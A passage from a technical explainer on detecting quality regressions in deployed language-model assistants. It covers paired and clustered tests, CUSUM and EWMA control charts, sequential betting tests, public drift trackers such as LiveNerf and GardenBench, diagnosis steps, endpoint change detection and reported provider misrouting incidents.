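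Researchers call such groups clusters. Miller found that allowing for them tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions based on 588 passages. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks each question in six wordings and counts the six as one independent unit. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered comparisons on the output of two common testing programs.

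### When the test finds no drop

Suppose tonight 14 items went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The score is still 90%, but the assistant may have got worse. With 28 flips, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.3 points, so the shop can't rule out a true drop of up to 2.2 points at the usual 95% confidence level. After the night with 18 losses and 10 gains, it can't rule out a drop of up to 4.2 points.

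To show that an update did no serious harm, the team has to decide beforehand how large a drop in score it would accept, say two points. The confidence interval for the change in score must then lie entirely above −2. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this procedure and warns that a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with an acceptable difference set in advance. Singh also calculates that it takes 1,855 items to show, with 80% power, that two models are within two points of each other. This assumes a flip rate of 12%, the median in 1,707 comparisons.

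The figure of 1,855 items looks too low. The result has to rule out both a two-point gain and a two-point drop, and with that many items it would do so only about 60% of the time, even if the models were equally good. Reaching 80% takes about 2,570 items. The shop only needs to rule out a drop, and Singh's formula is right for that. With a 7% flip rate, the formula gives about 1,080 items, nearly three times as many as the shop has.

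The total score can also stay the same while different people get right answers. The two models had identical scores in 145 of Singh's comparisons, but got different items right in 128 of them. Some of this is rerun noise, so the shop should compare the number of items that flip between right and wrong with the usual number for identical runs. If about 28 items usually flip between reruns and 60 flip tonight, half in each direction, the assistant's behaviour has almost certainly changed even though its score hasn't.

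## Reading score trends over many runs

When an assistant has not changed, each nightly paired test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a thirty-day month would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The shop's tests aren't independent, because each one compares a new run with the same baseline. Suppose the baseline is a single run. The shop's rerun noise has a standard deviation, σ, of 3.2 items, or 0.8 points. If the baseline happens to equal the assistant's true average of 360, an unchanged assistant will fail the test on about 1% of nights. If the baseline is one σ too high by chance, at 363, the same assistant will fail on about 9% of nights. At one and a half σ too high, it will fail on 20% of nights, or six false alarms a month.

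Averaged over all the baselines the shop might have stored, there are still 1.5 false alarms a month. But they come in bunches, so the chance of at least one in a month is about 40% instead of 79%. A cluster of alarms is therefore less convincing than it looks, because six alarms in a month may all come from one baseline run that scored high by luck.

### Fixed limits, weighted averages and cumulative sums

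Factories have had the same problem for a century. In the 1920s the American physicist Walter Shewhart drew the first control charts, which showed telephone manufacturers when a process had really changed. A chart that looks only for drops raises an alarm when

*xₜ* < *μ* − 3*σ*

where *xₜ* is tonight's score and *μ* is the baseline average. For the shop the limit is 360 − 3 × 3.2 = 350.4, so the alarm sounds at 350 correct items or fewer. An unchanged assistant scores that low about once in 741 nights. Tonight's 352 doesn't set it off.

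This chart uses only the latest night's score, so the assistant could score 353 every night for two weeks without triggering an alarm, even though chance would not be a believable explanation.

The exponentially weighted moving average, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, gives earlier nights some influence. Each night it mixes the new score into a running average:

*zₜ* = *λxₜ* + (1 − *λ*)*zₜ₋₁*

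With *λ* at 0.2, tonight's score makes up 20% of the average, last night's 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The average varies less than the scores do, so its limit can be closer to the baseline, at *μ* − 3*σ*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)). Here the square root is one third, so the limit is 356.8 items.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the British statistician E. S. Page. It adds up the shortfalls:

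*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + (*μ* − *xₜ*) − *kσ*)

Each night the shop subtracts an allowance, *kσ*, from the total so that small shortfalls don't add up, and it never lets the total go below zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds *hσ*. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, which give the shop an allowance of 1.6 items and an alarm above 16.

Suppose the assistant loses about one σ, or three items. Ten nights might look like this:

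| Night | Score | Weighted average (alarm below 356.8) | CUSUM (alarm above 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 358 | 359.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 354 | 358.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 361 | 359.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 353 | 357.8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 357 | 357.6 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 360 | 358.1 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 352 | 356.9 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 359 | 357.3 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 356 | 357.0 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 355 | 356.6 | 19.0 |

No score comes near the fixed limit of 350, but both other charts raise an alarm on the tenth night. The CUSUM also shows roughly when the drop began, which was probably around the last night its total was zero.

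Ten nights is typical for a CUSUM here. For the fixed limit, the average wait is one divided by the chance of crossing the limit on a given night. After a drop of one σ, the limit is two σ below the new average, the chance is 2.3%, and the wait is 44 nights. For the CUSUM, a good approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is

(*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the true drop in units of σ, minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. When Δ is zero, the wait is *b*². The same formula, with a true drop of zero, gives the average time between false alarms.

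| True drop | Nights to alarm, fixed limit | Nights to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | about 940 |
| 0.4 points (½σ) | 161 | 38 |
| 0.8 points (1σ) | 44 | 10 |
| 1.6 points (2σ) | 6 | 4 |
| 2.0 points (2½σ) | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 points (3σ) | 2 | about 2.5 |

The CUSUM detects small drops much faster than the fixed limit and has slightly fewer false alarms. The two charts do equally well on the two-point drop in the running example, and the fixed limit is a little faster on larger drops. Plotting both takes no extra work, but each chart adds its own false alarms.

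When an alarm sounds, the shop can run the set five more times that night for about $25. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 items, so a real loss of eight will be obvious.

These waiting times assume that σ is right and that each night's noise is independent of the last. The shop should estimate σ from scores on different nights, because back-to-back runs may share the same server load and vary less than nightly runs do. GPT-4o's performance on Tschisgale and Wulff's physics task varied in daily and weekly cycles, which suggests that the independence assumption can fail. If bad nights tend to follow bad nights, a CUSUM will raise false alarms more often than the table shows.

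A cruder rule ignores σ and raises an alarm when the score falls outside a fixed band, such as 90% to 110% of the baseline, on two runs in a row. Such a band is meaningful only once the noise has been measured, because the same percentages can be too wide for one test and too narrow for another. For the shop, the bottom of the band is 324 items, so an assistant that had lost seven percentage points would almost never trigger the alarm. On a test with 50 tasks, a pass rate of 50% and day-to-day noise of 7 percentage points, the band runs from 45% to 55%. An unchanged model would fall outside it on nearly half of all days, and on both of two consecutive days nearly a quarter of the time.

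### Choosing the baseline

On a chart, a baseline that is too high looks the same as a drop in the score. If the shop's baseline came from one run that was one σ too high, its CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every ten nights, as often as it would raise a real one if the assistant's score had dropped by three items.

Averaging more baseline runs makes the baseline more accurate, but slowly. The average of ten runs has a standard error of one item. If that average is one item too high, the time between false alarms falls from 741 nights to 275 for the fixed limit, and from 940 to about 94 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM is affected more because its sensitivity to small drops also makes it sensitive to small errors in the baseline. With thirty baseline runs, which cost the shop about $150, a baseline one standard error too high would give the CUSUM a false alarm about every 225 nights.

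Some teams compare each run with the average of the previous seven so that they don't have to store a baseline. This rolling baseline hides slow decline. Suppose the assistant loses one item every ten nights, perhaps because staff keep adding pages that confuse the search component. The midpoint of the previous seven nights is four nights back, so each new score is on average only 0.4 items below the baseline. After a year the assistant has lost 36 items, or nine percentage points, but the average gap is still 0.4 items. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would catch the decline in about a month.

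A rolling baseline can also hide a sudden drop. After seven nights at the lower level, the baseline contains only the lower scores, and the chart looks normal again. If nobody acted on the alarm in the first week, it may not go off again.

The shop has to update the fixed baseline when it deliberately changes the assistant. It should record the date and the reason, and compare the new baseline with both the original and the previous one. Otherwise five successive updates that each lower the score by half a point could all pass review, and the assistant would be 2.5 points worse than at launch.

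### Tests that allow daily checking

Control charts eventually raise a false alarm. Another family of tests keeps the chance of ever raising one below a chosen level, even if someone checks the results every day and stops whenever they like. The idea goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 work on gambling and Abraham Wald's wartime work on inspecting munitions.

These tests are easiest to understand as a bet. Like the paired test, the bet relies on losses and gains being equally likely when nothing has changed. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that losses are more common than gains. Each loss multiplies its money by 1.2, and each gain multiplies it by 0.8. These multipliers average to 1, so if the system hasn't changed, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore declare a regression when the money reaches $20,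 with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% no matter how many nights it has been checking.

A night with 14 losses and 6 gains multiplies the money by 1.2¹⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 3.4. Three such nights would take it past $20. A bolder bet, with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6, would pass $20 in two nights. But after a drop of only three items, with perhaps 23 losses and 17 gains over two nights, the bolder bet loses money and would probably never detect the change.

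The bet is fair only if each night has its own baseline run. With a single stored baseline, an item that passed by luck in the baseline run would count as a loss repeatedly. Thirty baseline runs would cover a month.

The betting test also becomes slower to detect a drop if it runs indefinitely, because noise gradually reduces the shop's money while the assistant is healthy. After thirty unchanged nights with ten losses and ten gains each, the shop would have about five millionths of a dollar left, and a two-point drop would take thirteen nights to detect instead of three. A CUSUM avoids this because it never goes below zero, but it occasionally raises a false alarm. The betting test is therefore better for a question with a starting date, such as whether the assistant got worse after Google rerouted its model on 8 October, while the CUSUM is better for monitoring with no end date.

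### Many slices and rare failures

If the shop tests each of its eight slices at the 5% level every night, and the slices vary independently, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm each night. Similarly, eight CUSUM control charts that each raise a false alarm every 940 nights will together raise one about every 117. Raising *h* from 5 to 7 brings this back to nearly 900 nights, but detecting a one-σ drop in a slice then takes about 14 nights instead of 10.

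Tracking each slice separately is worth the effort because a problem in one slice is easy to miss in the total. If the shop's noise is spread evenly, a 50-item slice has a σ of about 1.1 items. Suppose the assistant starts to get seven more gift-return items wrong. That drop is more than six σ for the slice, so it would almost certainly cross the slice's fixed limit on the first night. The same drop is only 2.2 σ for the whole set, so it would take about five nights to cross the fixed limit there.

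For rare failures, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of such events, gives a better alarm limit than three standard deviations above the average. Suppose staff confirm, on average, one invented promise of money every two nights. The three-standard-deviation limit would be 0.5 + 3 × √0.5, or about 2.6, so three in one night would raise an alarm. But counts of rare events are lopsided, and three or more would turn up by chance about every 70 nights, ten times as often as a three-σ limit is supposed to allow. With the alarm set at four, chance alone would trigger it about every 570 nights.

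That limit would be slow to catch an increase, though. If the assistant began to invent promises twice as often, the shop would wait an average of 53 nights for a night with four or more. A CUSUM of the counts works better here too. To detect a doubling, the shop keeps a running total. Each night it adds the count, subtracts 0.72 (a value between the old rate of 0.5 and the new one of 1), and sets the total to zero if it would be negative.

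If 400 independent answers contain no invented promise, the true rate of invented promises could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Thirty nights with the same result don't lower that limit thirtyfold, because they repeat the same 400 questions.

### Three public trackers

A few weeks after a new model is released, some users say it has got worse. Several public projects now rerun fixed tests to check whether it has.

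*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an open-source project that began testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 24 September, about two and a half days after the model's launch. The project first asked the model 2,336 questions from exam-style and mathematics benchmarks, four times each. The model answered about 97% of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The project kept 78 that the model got right only some of the time, and has asked the same 78 every day since, along with 12 control questions, through a fixed version of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

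Daily scores swing too much to be useful, so LiveNerf compares ten-day windows. It also preregistered its threshold for declaring a change, which means the threshold was published before the results were known.

| Ten-day window | Median answer length, in tokens | Questions answered correctly | Difference from the first window (standard error 1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (baseline) | 588 | 58.4% | none |
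| Second | 606 | 59.2% | 0.7 points higher |
| Third | 594 | 57.1% | 1.5 points lower |

Neither later window met the threshold. LiveNerf puts its minimum detectable effect at about 6.6 points per window, so a smaller drop could easily have gone undetected. On this panel, 6.6 points is only about five questions. If only borderline questions were affected, a drop of that size would lower the score on the original 2,336 questions by just 0.2 points. The panel is much less suited to detecting a fault that makes the model fail questions it used to get right every time, because LiveNerf excluded those questions. The baseline would also already include any decline in the model's first two days.

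LiveNerf also tested its measurements by deliberately reducing the model's reasoning effort. Cutting effort from high to medium lowered accuracy by 4.2 ± 3.9 points and output tokens by 26%. Cutting it to low lowered accuracy by 8.3 ± 4.5 points and tokens by 62%. Output length therefore revealed the cuts much more clearly than accuracy did. Since the median length in the real series stayed within about 3% of the baseline, the evidence that nobody reduced the effort is stronger than the evidence that accuracy held steady. Length is worth charting for any deployed system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identifies a change in default reasoning effort as one of three causes of the complaints.

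Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 was harder to detect. Accuracy fell by 3.8 ± 6.3 points, and the number of tokens fell by about 23%. NinjaHawk rightly concludes that a test that can't reliably detect this swap from accuracy shouldn't be used to claim that no swap happened.

Another weakness of the panel is that choosing borderline questions also selects for faulty ones, because a good model will sometimes "fail" a question with a doubtful answer key. A review of 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 ambiguous questions. LiveNerf kept the panel frozen and published the problems with an analysis of how much they matter, which was better than repairing the test halfway through.

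By 27 October the study had 34 consecutive days of data and had been extended from 30 days to 45. Extending a study after seeing its results adds another chance of a false alarm, but with a 99% confidence threshold and three comparison windows, the total chance is still at most 3%.

Marginlab's tracker tests Claude Code on programming tasks. The news article *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker's Opus 4.6 version runs 50 tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark each day and combines the results by week and month. A change is statistically significant at the 5% level if it reaches 13.8 points with 50 results, 4.8 with 350 or 2.3 with 1,400. The daily figure is of little use for detecting anything but very large changes, and testing at the 5% level every day should produce about 18 false alarms a year.

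The monthly threshold may also be too tight. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so if 50 results require 13.8 points, 1,400 should require about 2.6. These margins appear to treat the baseline as exact. If the baseline were as noisy as the monthly score, the threshold would be about 3.7 points.

Marginlab has one advantage over LiveNerf in that it runs Claude Code directly, without adding its own testing program around it. The three faults Anthropic described affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. A tracker pinned to an old version of Claude Code might miss a fault introduced in a newer one. Pinning the version makes it easier to tell whether the model has changed, but using the current version comes closer to what customers experience.

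GardenBench, the daily benchmark by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, covers more models but has less protection against random variation. It has roughly 105 small tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a cipher, and each model gets one attempt per run. During the last two weeks of August 2026, scores fluctuated from day to day and some models swapped places in the ranking. The researchers found no consistent trend for any model, but they take the fluctuations as a sign that models "may both progress and degrade post-deployment".

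The design can't support that reading, because the paper reports no same-day repeat runs from which to measure rerun noise. A rough estimate suggests this noise could explain the swaps. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.3 points for scores like these on 105 tasks. If rerun noise is a little over half of that, as it was in Arnob's ten identical runs, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points for each model's score and 3.5 for the gap between them. GPT-5.5 would then score higher about two days in five even if neither model changed.

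Some of the swaps may not reflect new data. In the paper, GPT-5.5 is ahead on both 23 and 26 August, but it was scheduled to run only once a week.

An earlier trial in July has a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The paper suggests the dip and the change are connected. But the score on 26 July was the model's highest so far, at almost 75%, and a record score is usually followed by a lower one. With more than a dozen models and nine days of results, it was also likely that at least one model would dip shortly before some announcement.

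Strict grading can also move scores. GardenBench requires an exact match, and Anthropic's models often added reasoning when told to return only the answer, which caused correct answers to fail. An update that only stopped the extra text would look like a large gain in ability.

Running everything twice on a few days, at under $50 a run, would measure the noise directly. The project could then compare fourteen-day averages instead of daily scores. If the noise is about 2.5 points a day, comparing two of these averages could detect a real drop of about 2.4 points in any model that runs daily.

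## Finding what caused a drop

Suppose the refund assistant gets 344 of its 400 items right tonight. Since the baseline, 24 items have gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score is below the control chart's limit of 350, so noise probably doesn't explain the drop. The cause could be the model, the shop's own software or the test. The shop can find out which by working through six checks in order, starting with the easiest.

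| Check | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the set again at once | The score is still low | Bad luck, or a fault that has already passed |
| 2. Regrade the stored baseline answers with today's grader | They get the same score as before | A change in the grader |
| 3. Read the old and new answers to the flipped items | The new answers really are worse | An outdated answer key, timeouts and blocked requests |
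| 4. Run a control arm, something known not to have changed, through the same test | Its score hasn't moved | A fault in the questions or the test program |
| 5. Send the baseline night's requests straight to the provider | The answers are good again | The model and the software that serves it |
| | The answers are still bad | The shop's search component, tools and other software |
| 6. Undo recent changes one at a time | The score recovers after one of them | The other changes |

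### Checking the test

Five reruns show whether the same items fail every time. An item that the healthy assistant gets right half the time would fail all five reruns only once in 32 times, so the items that always fail are the ones to read first. If different items fail in each run, the fault probably hits requests at random. For example, a faulty server that handled a tenth of the requests and corrupted half of its answers would reduce the shop's correct answers by about 18 a run, with different items affected each time.

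Regrading exposes a judge that has become stricter, but not one that misreads the assistant's new style.

Since eight items improved, roughly 8 of the 24 losses are probably rerun noise and have no cause to find. The other 16 may have something in common. If they all concern gift returns, the stored passages may show that the search component fetched the same new page for each. If the answers stop mid-sentence, someone may have lowered the output length limit. Failures spread evenly over the eight slices suggest a cause that affects every request, such as the system prompt, the settings or the model. The stored model identifier may also show that an alias now points to a different model version.

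For the control arm, the shop could run an open-weight model on its own machine with the same questions and grader. If someone reset the test database and deleted the invented orders, both models would fail the items that need an order record, and the shop would know that the cause was in the test. The control model must normally pass those items, because otherwise its score on them couldn't drop.

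On a public benchmark, the other models tested can serve as controls for a model whose score has dropped. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* describes small changes in the company's benchmark scores since 16 October 2026. On catalyst and scenario analysis, several models' scores fell by the same 0.07 points, including those of Claude Opus 5.5 (to 8.14) and Grok 4.7 (to 7.97). Every model measured scored lower on extracting structure from documents, and most scored higher on writing public responses. Fronset attributes these shared changes to the tasks, because separate changes to the models would be unlikely to produce the same figure. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored lower on every task, with a drop of 0.13 points on catalyst and scenario analysis. Subtracting the shared 0.07 leaves 0.06 points that might be due to the model itself.

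This interpretation comes from Fronset, a vendor that sells a service that chooses models using these scores. Fronset gives no cause for the movements and no figure for rerun noise, so the remaining 0.06 could be chance. But a change to one model can't explain why several companies' models moved together. A stricter judge would normally lower some models' scores more than others, so the identical drops may come from a change in how Fronset calculates its scores.

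### Checking the application

If the test is sound, the shop can send the baseline night's requests directly to the provider, with the same prompt, passages and settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an informative comparison of this kind, made when an engineer tried to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a widely used serving engine. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model on vLLM produced 218.

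The engineer prepared the full text of each prompt separately and sent it to a lower-level interface that passes text to the model unchanged. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant the model worked and the fault was in how vLLM prepared its prompts. vLLM had dropped a setting that adds a marker at the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer also found that vLLM garbled empty messages and rejected some usable tool calls because of their ID format. After the fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining invalid calls were for tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can write.

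When the fault is in the application, the shop lists everything it has changed since the last good nightly run and restores the old versions one at a time. If the list is long, it's faster to undo half the changes at once, see which half contains the fault, and keep halving that group. This finds one bad change among eight in three rounds. Each round reruns only the 24 failed items, five times each, which costs about $1.50.

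When a team undoes a suspected change to see whether the score recovers, it has to rerun the current version as well, because items that failed by chance may pass the next time anyway. If that change caused the drop, putting it back should make the items fail again. Sometimes two changes, such as a longer prompt and a lower limit on total length, are harmful only in combination, and undoing either one restores the score.

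If nothing the shop undoes helps and direct requests still fail, the next suspect is the provider.

### Detecting a changed model without grading

OpenAI returns a code, `system_fingerprint`, meant to help customers notice changes to the system behind a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this code from six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify a fixed system. If the code also changes on nights when scores hold steady, a new code on the night of a drop is weak evidence that a system change caused it.

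Statistical tests on the model's output are more useful. The cheapest is log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced. It sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares the averages from two batches:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

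Here *n* is the number of different tokens seen in either batch, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two batches. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0, *S* is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. A permutation test then pools the responses and repeatedly divides them at random into two new batches. The p-value is the share of divisions that give an *S* at least as large as the one from the original batches.

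Chauvin and colleagues tried this test on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Its AUROC for detecting the alterations was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in cost is more striking. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with the test and $332 with the benchmark. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, though, and the test needs a batch. During a diagnosis, the shop could send 24 requests at once for less than a tenth of a cent, provided it had saved some responses from before the drop.

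The researchers used a stricter rule for the survey that found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The survey could have missed subtler changes, including on OpenAI's endpoints, where it found no changes. It could also flag harmless changes. On the host Chutes, one model's tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts text to tokens.

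Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. Suppose that after some short input the model gives "Sure" a probability of 40.01% and "Yes" 39.99%. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors can change which of the two it outputs from one request to the next. If a small change to the model moves the probabilities to 41% and 39%, every answer will start with "Sure". On an ordinary input, where the top token has 90% and the next has 5%, such a small change would have no visible effect.

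To find border inputs, B3IT sends short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then compares them with three new answers to each at every check. Three answers are a small sample, since even an exactly tied input gives the same token all three times a quarter of the time, but averaging over the five inputs reduces this problem. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only differences that lasted at least four days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight changes, in which the host redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

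Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The survey excluded endpoints with an average price above 50 cents per million tokens, which would rule out most of today's leading models. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible.

Other methods compare longer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same character, then calculate:

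average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2 − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. In summer 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. A team that ran its baseline ten times already has the first batch.

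*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text such as word count, sentiment and the share of long words. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, 50% of the old answers might have at most 60 words, compared with 38% of the new ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. With 400 answers from each night, a gap has to reach about 10 points to be significant at the 5% level.

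Subtle changes take far more text to detect. With 22,000 texts in each sample, a version of the test based on how predictable the text was couldn't detect that 1% of one sample came from another model, but it did detect a difference of four percentage points in the mix. OpenAI has since retired most of the models in the study. Word count was among the features that separated the models well, which fits LiveNerf's experience with output length.

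For agents, *AgentProv* compares how often a model chooses each tool. A test like this could show that the refund assistant had started looking up orders less often, even if its wording hadn't changed.

### Why a changed model isn't necessarily worse

None of these tests shows that the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues' distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems. Sometimes two versions both failed nearly every problem but wrote different wrong answers. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions could do so only when about one in sixteen was deleted. That sensitivity helps show when a model changed, but customers might never notice such a small change.

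*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence of change over time. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it doesn't show that customers got worse answers.

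A model can also get worse without triggering an alarm. If a provider shortened answers when its servers were busy, the first token might stay the same, and then neither log-probability tracking nor B3IT would detect the change.

When diagnosing a drop, the timing of an alarm matters most. If *S* jumped on Tuesday afternoon and the golden-set score fell that night, the shop has good reason to suspect the provider and can give it a specific time to investigate. If *S* stayed flat, the shop should recheck its own changes.

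### Comparing hosts of the same model

A customer can compare one host's version of an open-weight model with a reference, such as the developer's own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of Kimi K2. It then measures how closely the host's decisions to call a tool agree with the official service's, using an F1 score, and how many of the calls have the correct format. Some results from 15 November 2025, for the version called K2 0905, were:

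| Host | Agreement with the official service (F1) | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

The model called tools only half as often on Nebius as on the official service. On Together it called them about as often as it did on the official service, but more than a quarter of the calls were malformed. A single accuracy score might not have distinguished these two faults.

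Moonshot set its pass mark by rerunning its own service as a control. The new answers agreed with the reference at an average F1 of only 84%, so Moonshot accepts hosts that score above 80%. For K2 Thinking, which is more variable, the average was 76% and the pass mark is 73%. Without these reruns, a healthy K2 Thinking host that scored 76% would have looked faulty.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the poor results that users reported for K2 Thinking to incorrect sampling settings. Before running any benchmarks, the company's newer verifier therefore checks that a host enforces the right settings. Each benchmark targets particular faults. Long mathematics answers, for example, can reveal memory-cache bugs and damage from quantization that short answers hide. The whole procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot competes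 with the hosts it ranks, but it has published half of the tool-calling requests so that others can repeat much of the test.

A host can do well on this test and still change often. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that DeepInfra was the least stable of the K2 0905 hosts they monitored, and nearly every check of it found a change. That month, DeepInfra passed Moonshot's agreement test and formatted every tool call correctly.

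Customers who buy a closed model through a reseller can check whether it has been swapped for another by comparing its answers with those from the developer's API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare how often each option comes up. Their audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced, and it detected nearly all substitutions. But the correct model can also fail the audit if the reseller changes its instructions or settings. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the researchers made larger changes, such as adding a persona to the system prompt.

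If the shop uses a reseller, it can send the 24 failed items to both the reseller and the developer's API, with identical prompts and settings. If only the reseller's answers are bad, the shop can switch to the developer's API while the reseller investigates.

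## Regressions that evaluations missed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several faults that reached customers while both companies were running evaluations. Outsiders can't check the traffic figures in these accounts, but there is enough detail to work out what a nightly golden set would have caught.

### A fault in one request out of 125

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

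Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and its engineers did spot checks and tried changes on small groups of users first, but none of this caught the fault. Anthropic later said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the result misses them.

About three requests in a run of 400 would have been misrouted. If misrouting spoils half of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the refund assistant loses an average of 1.4 correct answers a night, while its score varies by about three even when nothing is wrong. The table shows how long the shop's CUSUM chart would take to raise an alarm and the chance that a run includes at least one misrouted request.

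| Share of requests affected | Affected requests in a run of 400 | Correct answers lost | Nights until a CUSUM alarm | Chance of at least one affected request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 400 | 51% |
| 0.8% | 3.2 | 1.4 | about 46 | 96% |
| 16% | 64 | 29 | 1 | nearly 100% |

With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the alarm would take about 46 nights to go off, and the load-balancing change came after 24. To detect a drop that small reliably in one night, the shop would have to ask about 24,000 questions, which would cost roughly $300. With 16% misrouted, the drop would be obvious, but a run at 2 a.m. measures only the share of requests misrouted at that hour.

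Anthropic could have found the fault with far fewer questions by recording which server produced each test answer. A week of 400-question runs would include about 22 misrouted answers. On the same assumptions, about 12 of those would be wrong, compared with about two if a healthy server had answered them. The shop can't do this because it doesn't know which server handled each of its requests.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that it says distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous runs would help catch a fault that peaks for an hour, but they wouldn't be enough to catch the 0.8% fault unless they were also large, sensitive or broken down by server.

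About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, far more than the 0.8% rate might suggest. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each message had been routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A golden set of single questions can't show how that affects a conversation, so some items need several turns, which the test program has to send one after another as a customer would.

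The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that resells Claude, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so a team sending 400 requests a night there would have encountered it less than once in 600 nights on average.

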